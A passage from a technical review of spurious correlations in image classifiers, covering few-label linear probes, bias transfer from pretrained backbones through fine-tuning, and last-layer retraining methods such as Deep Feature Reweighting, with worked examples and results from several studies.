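| EVA-02 | 33.3 ± 5.3% | 50.1% | 59.8 ± 13.3% | 90.4% |
| MoCo-v3 | 31.8 ± 2.5% | 35.8% | 67.4 ± 5.7% | 74.3% |

With one image per class, DINOv2 was the best backbone on Spawrious and the worst on Waterbirds. EVA-02's accuracy on Waterbirds typically varied by 13 points depending on which images were chosen, so its 2.7-point lead over DINOv2 is weak evidence that it is the better backbone there.

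The Waterbirds figures are also hard to interpret because they are plain accuracies, which a bias towards landbirds can raise. If landbirds are as common in the test set as in the training set, a classifier that labels every image "landbird" would score about 77%. No backbone reached this level with one real image per class. CLIP's higher score could mean that its probes relied less on the background, or only that they predicted "landbird" more often. With Cazenavette and colleagues' synthetic images, MoCo-v3 scored 77.8% with no measurable variation between runs, as would be expected if the probe had labeled nearly every image "landbird".

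*Spawrious* provides clearer evidence because its test images show breeds against different backgrounds from those in training. DINOv2's lead there suggests that its representation makes breeds easier to separate even when the background is misleading. The synthetic images also support this, since those made with DINOv2 show recognisable dogs, while those made with MoCo-v3 show mostly scenery. However, DINOv2 may simply be better at recognising dog breeds. With one random image per class on Stanford Dogs, an ordinary set of 120 breeds, it scored 51.9%, compared with 36.6% for MoCo-v3 and 23.3% for CLIP.

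### Number and composition of labels

*Spawrious* can also test whether a shortage of labels itself leads to shortcuts, because its full training set contains no more conflicting examples than a set of four images. Accuracy on the test images rose with the size of the training set for all four backbones, by 17 points for EVA-02 and by 4 to 10 for the others, so extra labels with the same bias do not always make a classifier rely more on the environment. More images of each breed may have taught the probe more about the dogs, even though those images did not conflict with the background cue.

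A simple extension of the earlier worked example shows how the number of labels and the share of conflicting ones interact. The background coordinate is now ±*B* instead of ±5, and every labelled image has its own private coordinate of 20. The labelled set contains *m* matching images and *k* conflicting ones, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds in each group.

All matching images have the same constraint apart from their private coordinates, so the shortest weight vector gives each of those coordinates the same weight. Together they act like a single coordinate of size 20/√*m*. The conflicting images' private coordinates act like one of size 20/√*k*. Solving for the max-margin probe gives weights proportional to

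object: 4*B*² + 400/*k* + 400/*m*

background: *B*(400/*k* − 400/*m*).

When matching and conflicting images are equally common, the background's weight is zero. Otherwise, the probe classifies a new bird on a mismatched background correctly if the object's weight exceeds *B* times the background's weight, which means

(*B*² − 1)/*k* < *B*²/100 + (*B*² + 1)/*m*.

The table gives the approximate number of labels needed to satisfy this condition for different values of *B* and different shares of conflicting images.

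| Size of background coordinate (*B*) | 5% conflicting | 10% conflicting | 20% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 155 | any number | any number |
| 1.5 | 960 | 395 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,370 | 610 | 220 |
| 5 | 1,810 | 845 | 350 |

Availability makes the most difference when the two features are almost equally available. When 5% of images are conflicting, raising *B* from 1.1 to 1.5 increases the number of labels needed sixfold, while raising it from 2 to 5 increases the number by only a third. Once the background is much easier to use than the object, the main obstacle is how easily the probe can memorise the conflicting images. The exact numbers depend on the private coordinate of 20, and real images do not divide neatly into shared and private parts.

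Adding labels can help or harm in this model. If the share of conflicting images stays fixed, a larger sample contains more of them. They become harder to memorise, and the probe eventually uses the object enough to classify them. Adding only matching images can make the probe worse. With *B* = 5 and ten conflicting images, it classifies new mismatched birds correctly when there are 12 matching images but incorrectly when there are 14.

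Without conflicting images, more labels strengthen whichever feature is larger. A new waterbird on land has a score of (1 − *B*²)/(1 + *B*² + 400/*m*). For *B* = 5, this is −0.11 with two labelled images, −0.36 with ten and −0.91 with a thousand. The probe is nearly undecided with two labels, so small peculiarities of a real image could determine its answer, but it is reliably wrong with a thousand. If the object coordinate is larger than the background coordinate, the score is positive and more labels make the correct answer more secure.

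This gives some support to Zheng and colleagues' interpretation that labels with a shared bias can reinforce it, and is consistent with DINOv2's improvement on *Spawrious*. It does not explain why MoCo-v3 also improved slightly with more images, though it remained poor. The model predicts a decline if MoCo-v3's representation favoured the environment as strongly as its synthetic images suggest. But the model leaves out variation among dogs of the same breed, and learning about that variation may have outweighed any stronger reliance on the environment.

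Having few labels therefore makes shortcuts more likely, but a model can also learn them from a large labeled dataset, as the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on all of Waterbirds did. If only 40 images can be labeled, deliberately including 20 birds on mismatched backgrounds would do more to rule out the background as a predictor than adding hundreds of random images from a collection in which 95% of the backgrounds match.

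## Whether a backbone's own biases survive fine-tuning

Labelling birds on mismatched backgrounds can correct a correlation in the labelled images, but a classifier can also respond to a cue that none of those images contain. Suppose a backbone's pretraining photographs often showed dogs with their owners, and someone fine-tunes it to tell dogs from cats using photographs without people. Nothing in the new photographs links people with dogs, but the classifier may still call a cat a dog when a person is holding it, because the backbone's association has carried over, which is called bias transfer. An ordinary test set would also contain no people, so it would not expose the problem.

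### Why old weights can survive

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the effect with a linear classifier that computes the score *w*·*x*. Pretraining has given it the weights *w*₀. They define a bias as a direction *v* in the input to which the classifier is very sensitive, so that |*w*₀·*v*| is large. Fine-tuning starts from *w*₀, and the argument has four steps:

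1. For a labelled image *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ (0 or 1), the gradient of the logistic loss is (σ(*w*·*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, where σ converts a score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of *x*ᵢ.
2. Every update therefore adds multiples of labelled images to the weights. After any number of updates, the weights are *w*₀ + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ for some numbers *c*ᵢ.
3. If *v* is perpendicular to every labelled image, each product *x*ᵢ·*v* is zero. The new weights then satisfy *w*·*v* = *w*₀·*v*, and the classifier is exactly as sensitive to *v* as before.
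4. The multiples and sums of *n* images, called their span, fill at most *n* dimensions. If the input has *d* dimensions and *d* is larger than *n*, the old weights survive in at least *d* − *n* perpendicular directions.

The same holds for squared error and any other loss that depends on the weights only through the scores. With 40 images and 2,048 numbers per image, the weights stay unchanged along at least 2,008 directions. Most of a particular cue probably lies in those directions, though not necessarily all of it. If the cue pointed in a random direction, on average 98% of its squared length would lie outside the span of 40 images, compared with 50% for 1,024 images.

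A classifier can fit every fine-tuning label and still keep a bias from pretraining. Consider one that scores photographs by a weighted sum of two features. The first is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second is 1 if a person is present and 0 otherwise. The weights after pretraining are (0.5, 2). The labelled photographs contain no people, so every dog is at (1, 0) and every cat at (−1, 0). Training with squared error towards scores of +1 and −1 raises the first weight to 1 but leaves the second at 2, because the second feature is always 0. The classifier now fits every label, but it gives a cat with a person, at (−1, 1), a score of −1 + 2 = 1 and so labels it a dog. Adding one labelled cat with a person lets training change the second weight, and only the weights (1, 0) then fit all the labels exactly.

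A surviving weight does not always cause an error. With the logistic loss, the first weight keeps growing after the classifier has fitted the labels. Once it exceeds 2, the classifier classifies the cat with a person correctly, even though the second weight has not changed. A penalty on large weights would shrink the second weight, but usually very slowly. With the settings Salman and colleagues used to fine-tune a network on cats and dogs, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by less than 0.1%.

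### When the new images never show the cue

More labeled images do not correct a backbone's reliance on a spurious cue if none of them contain the cue. *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that learned to associate flames with cigarette lighters because most of its pictures of lighters showed a flame. Removing every flame from the fine-tuning images sets the flame coordinate to zero, so no gradient reaches the weight on that coordinate.

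*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restates this as a lemma. If every labelled example has the form [0, *x*₂] and the pretrained weights are [*w*₁, *w*₂] with *w*₁ nonzero, then *w*₁ remains nonzero after fine-tuning. The lemma holds for any number of examples.

Xue and colleagues propose a remedy called DISPEL, which puts the cue into every class. It replaces a picture *x* from another class with (1 − *s*)*x* + *sx*′, where *x*′ is a picture of a lighter with a flame and *s* is the lighter picture's share of the mixture. The label of *x* stays the same. Flames then no longer indicate one class, and training can change the flame weight. The method requires someone to know about the flame and have pictures of it.

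Roh and colleagues add that the new labels can introduce a different spurious feature while the old one survives. They imagine a duck classifier whose backbone relies on backgrounds and whose labelled ducks are mostly white, so the fine-tuned model uses both background and colour. The same thing happens in the two-number example if all the new dogs are on grass and all the new cats are indoors. With a third number, +1 for grass and −1 for indoors, training with squared error changes the weights from (0.5, 2, 0) to (0.75, 2, 0.25), so the classifier learns to use grass and still uses people.

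Roh and colleagues found that, in experiments on film and product recommendations, a fine-tuned language model did worse on shifted data than either the pretrained model or a model trained from scratch. Two sets of spurious features could explain this, though the result doesn't show what they are. Their method therefore combines the pretrained model with a small model trained from scratch, which can't inherit anything from pretraining.

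### A new last layer on a frozen backbone

The span argument assumes that fine-tuning continues from the old classifier's weights. But most users discard the old last layer because the new task has different classes, and train a new one initialized with small random weights. The last layer then has no old weights to preserve, but the bias can remain in the representation.

Suppose the frozen backbone has combined the two numbers from the example into one, *h* = animal + 2 × person. Photographs without people have *h* = 1 for dogs and *h* = −1 for cats, so a new last layer trained on them learns to label positive values "dog". A cat with a person has *h* = −1 + 2 = 1, so the layer mislabels it "dog".

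Adding labelled photographs with people does not solve this. Dogs now have *h* = 1 or 3 and cats have *h* = −1 or 1, so a dog alone and a cat with a person give the last layer the same input. Full fine-tuning could fix this by changing the 2 to 0 inside the backbone. If the representation contained a separate number for the person, a last layer could also fix it by subtracting the person's contribution. How much a linear probe can undo therefore depends on whether the backbone keeps the cue separate from the features the new task needs.

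### A yellow square planted in ImageNet

To test whether a planted cue transfers in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then adapted the network to other image datasets that did not contain the square. The method resembles a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a network to respond to a trigger.

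They measured transfer by the attack success rate, the probability that adding the square makes the classifier wrong about an image it had classified correctly:

attack success rate = Pr[*C*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y* | *C*(*x*) = *y*]

Here *C* is the classifier and *T* adds the square. The square may also cause some errors in a network trained without it, so the relevant comparison is with a backbone pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

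Planting the square raised the attack success rate on all the new datasets tested when the backbone was frozen, and raised it less under full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The square still transferred through frozen backbones, but after full fine-tuning all the other architectures seemed more robust than ResNet-18. The full fine-tuning result may therefore depend partly on the choice of network.

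A shortage of labels can't explain the results with a frozen backbone, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a ResNet-18 represents each image with only 512 numbers. The cue must have survived in the representation, as in the example with *h*.

Planting the square in more pictures made the original ImageNet classifier more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned models. Even a small share of marked pictures was enough for transfer, so a cue that is only weakly correlated with a label in the pretraining data may still transfer. The share of marked pictures may matter less after fine-tuning because fine-tuning discards the old last layer, where the link between the square and "dog" may have been strongest, and keeps the earlier layers, which may need few examples to start detecting the square. The experiment does not test this explanation.

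Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to pictures in every class of the new dataset. This removed the bias when they trained all the layers, but only partly when they froze the backbone.

### People, faces and tennis balls

A yellow square is easy to detect and has nothing to do with dogs, so it might behave differently from a cue in ordinary photographs. Salman and colleagues therefore built a source dataset from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They fine-tuned the resulting network on 485 new pictures of each animal, none with people. The fine-tuned classifier was still highly sensitive to people, whether or not the backbone was frozen. A network trained on pictures without people was also slightly sensitive to them, which the researchers attribute to other objects that appear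 alongside people. The biased source data strengthened this sensitivity.

They ran a similar test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with a network that classified faces as old or young. In the source data, 80% of the men were old and 80% of the women were young. The new data contained 5,000 old and 5,000 young faces, and women made up the same share of each group (100%, 80% or 50%), so age and gender were unrelated. In all three cases, and with either training method, the model still relied more on gender than one whose source data had been balanced.

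The cues in these two experiments are natural, but the researchers had selected the source images to strengthen the correlations. They also tested networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet, using a round yellow shape, which makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a pattern of chain links, which makes it more likely to predict "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither class. They pasted each cue onto CIFAR-10 test images and compared the pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The pretrained networks' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, both with a frozen backbone and after full fine-tuning, while the predictions of the networks trained from scratch stayed spread almost evenly over the ten classes.

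This shows that ImageNet pretraining causes the sensitivity, but not that the tennis-ball or fence labels do. A network pretrained on ImageNet without those two classes might show the same sensitivity, because it would still have learned to detect round shapes and repeated patterns. The yellow-square experiment gives stronger evidence about the specific cause because its control backbone differed only in the planted cue.

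Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, tested three classifiers on a bird photograph: a linear probe, a fully fine-tuned network and a network trained from scratch. All three identified the species correctly when they saw only the bird's head and tail, with the rest of the image blurred. Uncovering a patch with a bird feeder made the two pretrained classifiers wrong but did not affect the network trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues suggest that feeders appear with a different kind of bird in ImageNet.

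They also found that the fine-tuned network was wrong and the network trained from scratch was right on 3.08% of the test images in CUB, the dataset that supplies the birds in Waterbirds. Spurious features may not cause all of these errors. Some may occur because training on ImageNet's broad classes did little to make the backbone represent details such as neck colour, and any two networks will disagree on some images.

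### Rebalancing the new labels

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that bias transfers, but concluded that modest changes to the fine-tuning dataset can correct it. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50. Their biased backbone had learned to classify the people in CelebA as men or women, while three control backbones had learned to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned all four on 11 other facial attributes, using 1,024 labels for each. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, where a false positive is a picture in which the classifier wrongly detects the attribute.

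Wang and Russakovsky compared the gender backbone with whichever control was most biased, which made the test demanding. The gender backbone produced a more biased classifier than that control for four of the eleven attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

The bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new data and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. Ease of learning was measured by training a network on pictures in which gender and the attribute always matched, then testing which of the two it had learned. This measure is close to availability, and the result suggests that a backbone's bias matters most where the intended feature is already at a disadvantage.

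More labels usually reduced the difference between backbones. Classifiers fine-tuned from the biased and control backbones became similarly biased at about 512 labels for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Training from scratch gave less biased classifiers than fine-tuning either backbone, but they were much less accurate when labels were few.

The researchers then changed the composition of the fine-tuning data instead of the backbone. In one experiment, 20% of the pictures with bags under the eyes showed women and 80% men. They kept these proportions in the test set and changed them only in the 1,024 fine-tuning images. The table gives results for a backbone pretrained with MoCo. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the attribute scores higher than one without it.

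| Women's share of pictures with the attribute | AUC, new images collected | Bias, new images collected | AUC, images reweighted | Bias, images reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as at test) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A bias of −0.46 means that the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Moving from 20% to 40% removed most of this difference and lowered AUC by 0.03. That drop may overstate how much worse the classifier became, because gender still predicts the attribute in the test set and a classifier that doesn't use it has less information. Reweighting requires no new photographs but corrected less of the bias.

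With 128 labels, Wang and Russakovsky needed stronger changes. On COCO, with 5,000 labels, results were less regular and the biases were small from the start. For pictures of chairs, the bias of a backbone pretrained on scenes shrank from −0.024 to −0.002 after rebalancing, with no change in AUC.

### Associations in the representation before and after

Both groups measured errors in a classifier's answers. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, instead compared representations before and after full fine-tuning. For example, they measured how similar pictures of a car with a man, and of a car with a woman, are to pictures of a car alone. Their bias transfer score is the correlation between the rankings of these similarities before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means that fine-tuning left the order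 unchanged.

They tested six backbones on COCO, which has over 200,000 labelled images, and on Open Images, which has over 9 million.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Score after COCO | Score after Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.87 | 0.65 |
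| SimCLR | No labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo | No labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The score was lower after Open Images for five of the six backbones. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that a larger fine-tuning dataset is more likely to replace old associations with its own. The comparison is imperfect because they also used different pictures to score the two datasets.

The differences between backbones are less certain. The reported p-values imply that each score was computed from nine pairs of image sets for COCO and twelve for Open Images. With nine pairs, a score of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.97. The researchers suggest that label-free pretraining may transfer less bias, but the evidence is mainly MoCo's score, and SimCLR scored about as high as the label-trained ResNet-50 and BiT.

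A high score also doesn't always mean that a gender bias survived. Before fine-tuning, BiT represented a car alone as more similar to a car with a man than to a car with a woman. After fine-tuning on COCO, the two similarities were about equal, but BiT still scored 0.80 because most of the other similarities had kept their order.

Fine-tuning can also create an association. In a separate test, Ranjit and colleagues measured whether cars were closer to men, and fashion items closer to women, than the reverse. The association was statistically significant in four of the six backbones before fine-tuning on Open Images and in all six afterwards. An audit of the finished model alone would not show whether an association came from pretraining or from the new data.

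### Why the experiments disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing accounts for the different results when the yellow square appeared at random in the new data, but it doesn't explain why the people, gender and ImageNet cues also survived full fine-tuning. Whether the cue appears in the new images explains more of the difference in results.

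| Cue | In the new images | New labels | Frozen backbone | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | 2,040 or more | Transfers | Transfers less |
| Yellow square | Random in every class | 2,040 or more | Partly removed | Removed |
| People with dogs | Absent | 970 | Transfers | Transfers |
| Gender as a sign of age | Only women | 10,000 | Transfers | Transfers |
| Gender as a sign of age | Balanced | 10,000 | Transfers | Transfers |
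| Gender as a sign of bags under the eyes | Correlated | 1,024 | Not tested | Transfers |
| Gender as a sign of bags under the eyes | Correlation weakened | 1,024 | Not tested | Mostly removed |

Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning sets always included men and women, so training could change how the network used gender. In the experiment with cats and dogs, no labelled picture contained a person, so training had no examples that could correct how the network used features of people. The span argument predicts this difference.

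The result on balanced age data remains hard to reconcile with successful rebalancing, since the data contained both genders and gender did not help predict age. The source task may matter, because Salman and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned on the same question, whether a face is old or young. The old network therefore probably fitted many of the new labels from the start, and small errors produce small gradients, which leave more of the old solution in place. Wang and Russakovsky's gender backbone had to learn a new task. They also searched for good training settings and judged success by how far the bias fell, whereas Salman and colleagues tested whether any extra sensitivity remained, which is possible even after a large drop in bias.

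More labels do not always reduce an inherited bias, even when the cue is present. In a supplementary test, Wang and Russakovsky selected COCO images in which the objects strongly predicted gender. Increasing the labels from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between a gender-trained backbone and a control. They suggest such skewed data reward the network for keeping the correlation it already has.

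### Evidence from CLIP

A later study of CLIP, *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent transfer of social bias. It compared ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. Each was connected to the same language model, and the combined model was trained to caption images and answer questions about them. CLIP and the language model stayed frozen, so training changed only a small network between them. Across 28 combinations of bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone, the strongest correlation between bias before and after training was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

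The researchers argue that training against a shared language model makes the systems converge. This is supported by the rise in average similarity between the models' representations, from 0.940 to 0.994. But with ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The correlation would also be low if all ten models passed on a similar bias. The first training stage alone used 558,000 captioned images, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier trained on 40 labels.

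It is hard to choose an unbiased backbone in advance. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole image collection had the highest on pictures of guitars. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) also cites evidence that CLIP's demographic biases reach retrieval and image-generation systems. None of these studies repeats the planted-cue test on a recent backbone such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, so it is uncertain how far the ResNet results apply to them.

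### What a small label budget can correct

The choice of backbone will probably matter with 40 labels, far fewer than the 512 to 4,096 at which Wang and Russakovsky's backbones converged. Leaving a suspected cue out of the labelled images is a poor precaution, because nothing then corrects the backbone's existing association between the cue and a class. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the suspected cue is people, it would be better to label ten images of each animal with people and ten of each without. A linear probe may still fail if its frozen backbone mixes people with the features of dogs, but the labels would at least provide evidence against the association.

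A small number of well-chosen images can also help when the backbone's pretraining left out some kinds of object. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet backbone to recognise 15 household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world with a wide range of incomes. They used 128 labelled images, mostly from COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions. With 10% of the labels from Dollar Street, the ImageNet backbone's top-5 accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for a backbone pretrained on more geographically varied pictures. Raising the share to 20%, or about 13 more Dollar Street images, increased the ImageNet backbone's accuracy to 21.7%.

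## Correcting the classifier without replacing the backbone

A backbone can encode the intended feature well even when the classifier built on it makes little use of that feature. In that case, the correction that takes the fewest resources is to keep the backbone unchanged and adjust the last layer's weights on the backbone's output.

### Encoded and used

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on three versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

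| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any conflicting images misclassified most of its worst group when the background was present. With the background removed, it did almost as well as the other networks, so its representation contained the features that distinguish the birds, but the background outweighed them. The network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

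When Kirichenko and colleagues used the background as the label instead of the bird, the network relied too much on the bird, so the problem is not specific to backgrounds.

ImageNet pretraining may have supplied the bird features, so the researchers also trained small networks from scratch. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and was harder to recognise, showing handwritten 7s and 9s in one version, clothes in another and vehicles in the third. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. With a new last layer, the network could still tell a 7 from a 9 with 99% accuracy, compared with 92% for a control network that had learned only the top digits. With clothes or vehicles, it did about as well as the control, so there is no evidence that it had learned the intended feature in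 those versions. When the top digit conflicted with the label in 1% of the training pictures, the network beat the control in all three versions.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

The correction that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the ordinary training images, including their spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
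3. Build a group-balanced set from images that the network has not trained on. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the resulting weights.

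In a balanced set, the background carries no information about the label, so relying on it no longer reduces the error.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about 4 points on both datasets, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that is usually right. Group DRO, a method from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group. It reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it requires a group label for every training image.

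Step 3 worked better on CelebA when the rare images were new to the network. Worst-group accuracy was only 80.7% when the researchers reused training images, but rose to 89.0% when they left blond men out of step 1 and used them only to fit the last layer. They explain that a network represents a rare image it has trained on differently from a new image of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the training images does not suit new ones. Balancing the groups by drawing rare images more often, instead of discarding common ones, gave 67.7%. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' earlier finding that deleting matching images helps where reweighting does not.

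Balanced data may not explain the whole improvement. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that refitting the last layer on held-out images improves worst-group accuracy even when those images are as imbalanced as the training set. The researchers suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of each class's training images bunch together late in training, but their experiments did not support this explanation.

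### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The gains were smaller on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet ResNet-50 using Xiao and colleagues' images with random backgrounds. On test images whose background didn't match the object, the model named the background's class 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8%.

Style transfer can remove the original textures from ImageNet pictures. Refitting the last layer on 1.2 million pictures altered this way raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on both the altered and original pictures gave 74.5% accuracy and a shape bias of 30.6%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the altered pictures had a shape bias of 81.4%, so most of the possible increase in shape bias required different features, not just different last-layer weights.

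### The choice of backbone

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure how well a representation encodes the intended feature. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% with group DRO and 68.9% with ordinary training. After the last layer of both networks was refitted, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% to 89.9%. Across six image and text datasets, specialised training methods improved on ordinary training by at most 1 to 2 points after refitting, so their advantage came mainly from better weights in the last layer.

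The backbone made more difference. Among 78 networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds, those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. The best worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds, from a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and 92.2% on CelebA. When Izmailov and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the pretraining method, pretraining with class labels worked best, but label-free methods came close.

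Waterbirds results overstate what a strong backbone can do, because many of the dataset's species are ImageNet-21k classes. A ConvNeXt not trained on Waterbirds reached 94% with only a new last layer. The researchers advise against using the dataset as the main measure of feature learning.

A backbone with a good DFR score can still encode the background. A linear classifier using features from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds could still predict the background with about 91% worst-group accuracy. Fitting another last layer to the same backbone with biased labels could bring the shortcut back.

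### The cost in labels

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, so each balanced draw has 4 × 133 = 532 images, and in half of them the background conflicts with the bird type. Whoever assembles such a set must know the spurious feature and label it in every image.

Waterbirds is a constructed dataset, so it could include as many conflicting images as needed. Finding 133 photographs of waterbirds on land in a collection with the training set's proportions, where they make up 1.2% of images, would mean checking about 11,400 photographs. CelebA gives a realistic idea of the effort, since its validation set has 182 blond men among nearly 20,000 pictures, all labelled for both hair colour and gender.

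A dataset may have no examples of some groups. Izmailov and colleagues also studied chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many patients with the condition already had a chest drain to treat it, and a network can use the drain as a shortcut. The dataset had no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so a fully balanced set was impossible. Refitting the last layer on all the validation images raised the worst-group AUC only from 0.688 to 0.716.

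A smaller balanced set can work. In one variant on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the network only on images whose bird and background matched, then drew the balanced sets from the original training data. The smallest group in that data has 56 images, so each balanced set had 224, with 56 from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, although the researchers still used the larger validation set to choose settings.

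All these results also depend on thousands of labels in step 1. Someone with 40 labels would have to skip that step and fit the last layer directly on the pretrained backbone. A ResNet-50 fitted this way with several hundred balanced images scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA.

With only 40 labelled images, the best set would probably be ten from each group. The background would then no longer predict the label, but some combinations of the 2,048 features still could by chance. A suitable penalty helps to exclude these combinations. Without it, DFR scored about 5 points lower on Waterbirds, even with some 500 images. The penalty's strength is hard to choose with so few labels. If half of the 40 images are set aside for this, they include only five from each group, so measured worst-group accuracy can change only in steps of 20 points.

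### Methods that need fewer group labels

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduces AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on images that the first classifier predicts poorly. If that classifier relies on the background, many of these images will show birds on mismatched backgrounds, and nobody has to mark them. Holstege and colleagues note that AFR still uses group labels for part of the validation set.

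AFR performed nearly as well as DFR when Zaazou and Thomas applied both to frozen caption-trained backbones. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with CLIP was 89.1% for AFR and 91.3% for DFR, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary linear probe. With SigLIP 2, it was 91.3% for AFR and 92.2% for DFR.

NeuronTune (Zheng et al., 2025) uses no group labels. According to Holstege et al., it finds the dimensions of the representation that have high values when the model misclassifies a validation image, then removes those dimensions before fitting a new probe.

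Both methods rely on informative mistakes, which are scarce in a small labelled set. A probe that has fitted all 40 labels makes no mistakes on them, so some images have to be held back. If 5% of images are conflicting, ten held-back images will contain 0.5 conflicting images on average. Some of the mistakes will also be on birds that are hard to identify against any background.

### When a new last layer is not enough

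A new last layer cannot recover a feature that the backbone has merged with another, as in the earlier example of the animal and the person. Holstege and colleagues describe last-layer corrections as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient, citing Ye and colleagues (2023) and Le and colleagues (2024).

Results from Kirichenko and colleagues also show this limit. When they trained the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, fitting a last layer to the frozen ImageNet backbone gave 73.1%, while fine-tuning every layer on the balanced validation set gave 84.4%. On Waterbirds the two approaches were about equal, at 88.7% and 89.3%, which suggests that ImageNet pretraining prepares a ResNet-50 better for classifying birds than hair colour.

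The counterargument is that the backbone is easier to improve than the correction method. After fine-tuning on the full CelebA training set, the same architecture reached 88.3% with a new last layer, while reinitialising and retraining its last block of layers on the balanced set gave 83.0%. Izmailov and colleagues also reached 88.3% with a very large ConvNeXt that was not fine-tuned on CelebA. Someone with 40 labels can't fine-tune on that scale but can use a larger pretrained backbone, provided that a public one encodes the feature they need.

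### How full fine-tuning distorts features

If the backbone doesn't encode the intended feature well enough, the user has to train more layers, which can damage useful features. *FD-Align* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites the finding by Kumar and colleagues (2022) that full fine-tuning makes a pretrained model less accurate on data unlike the fine-tuning set.

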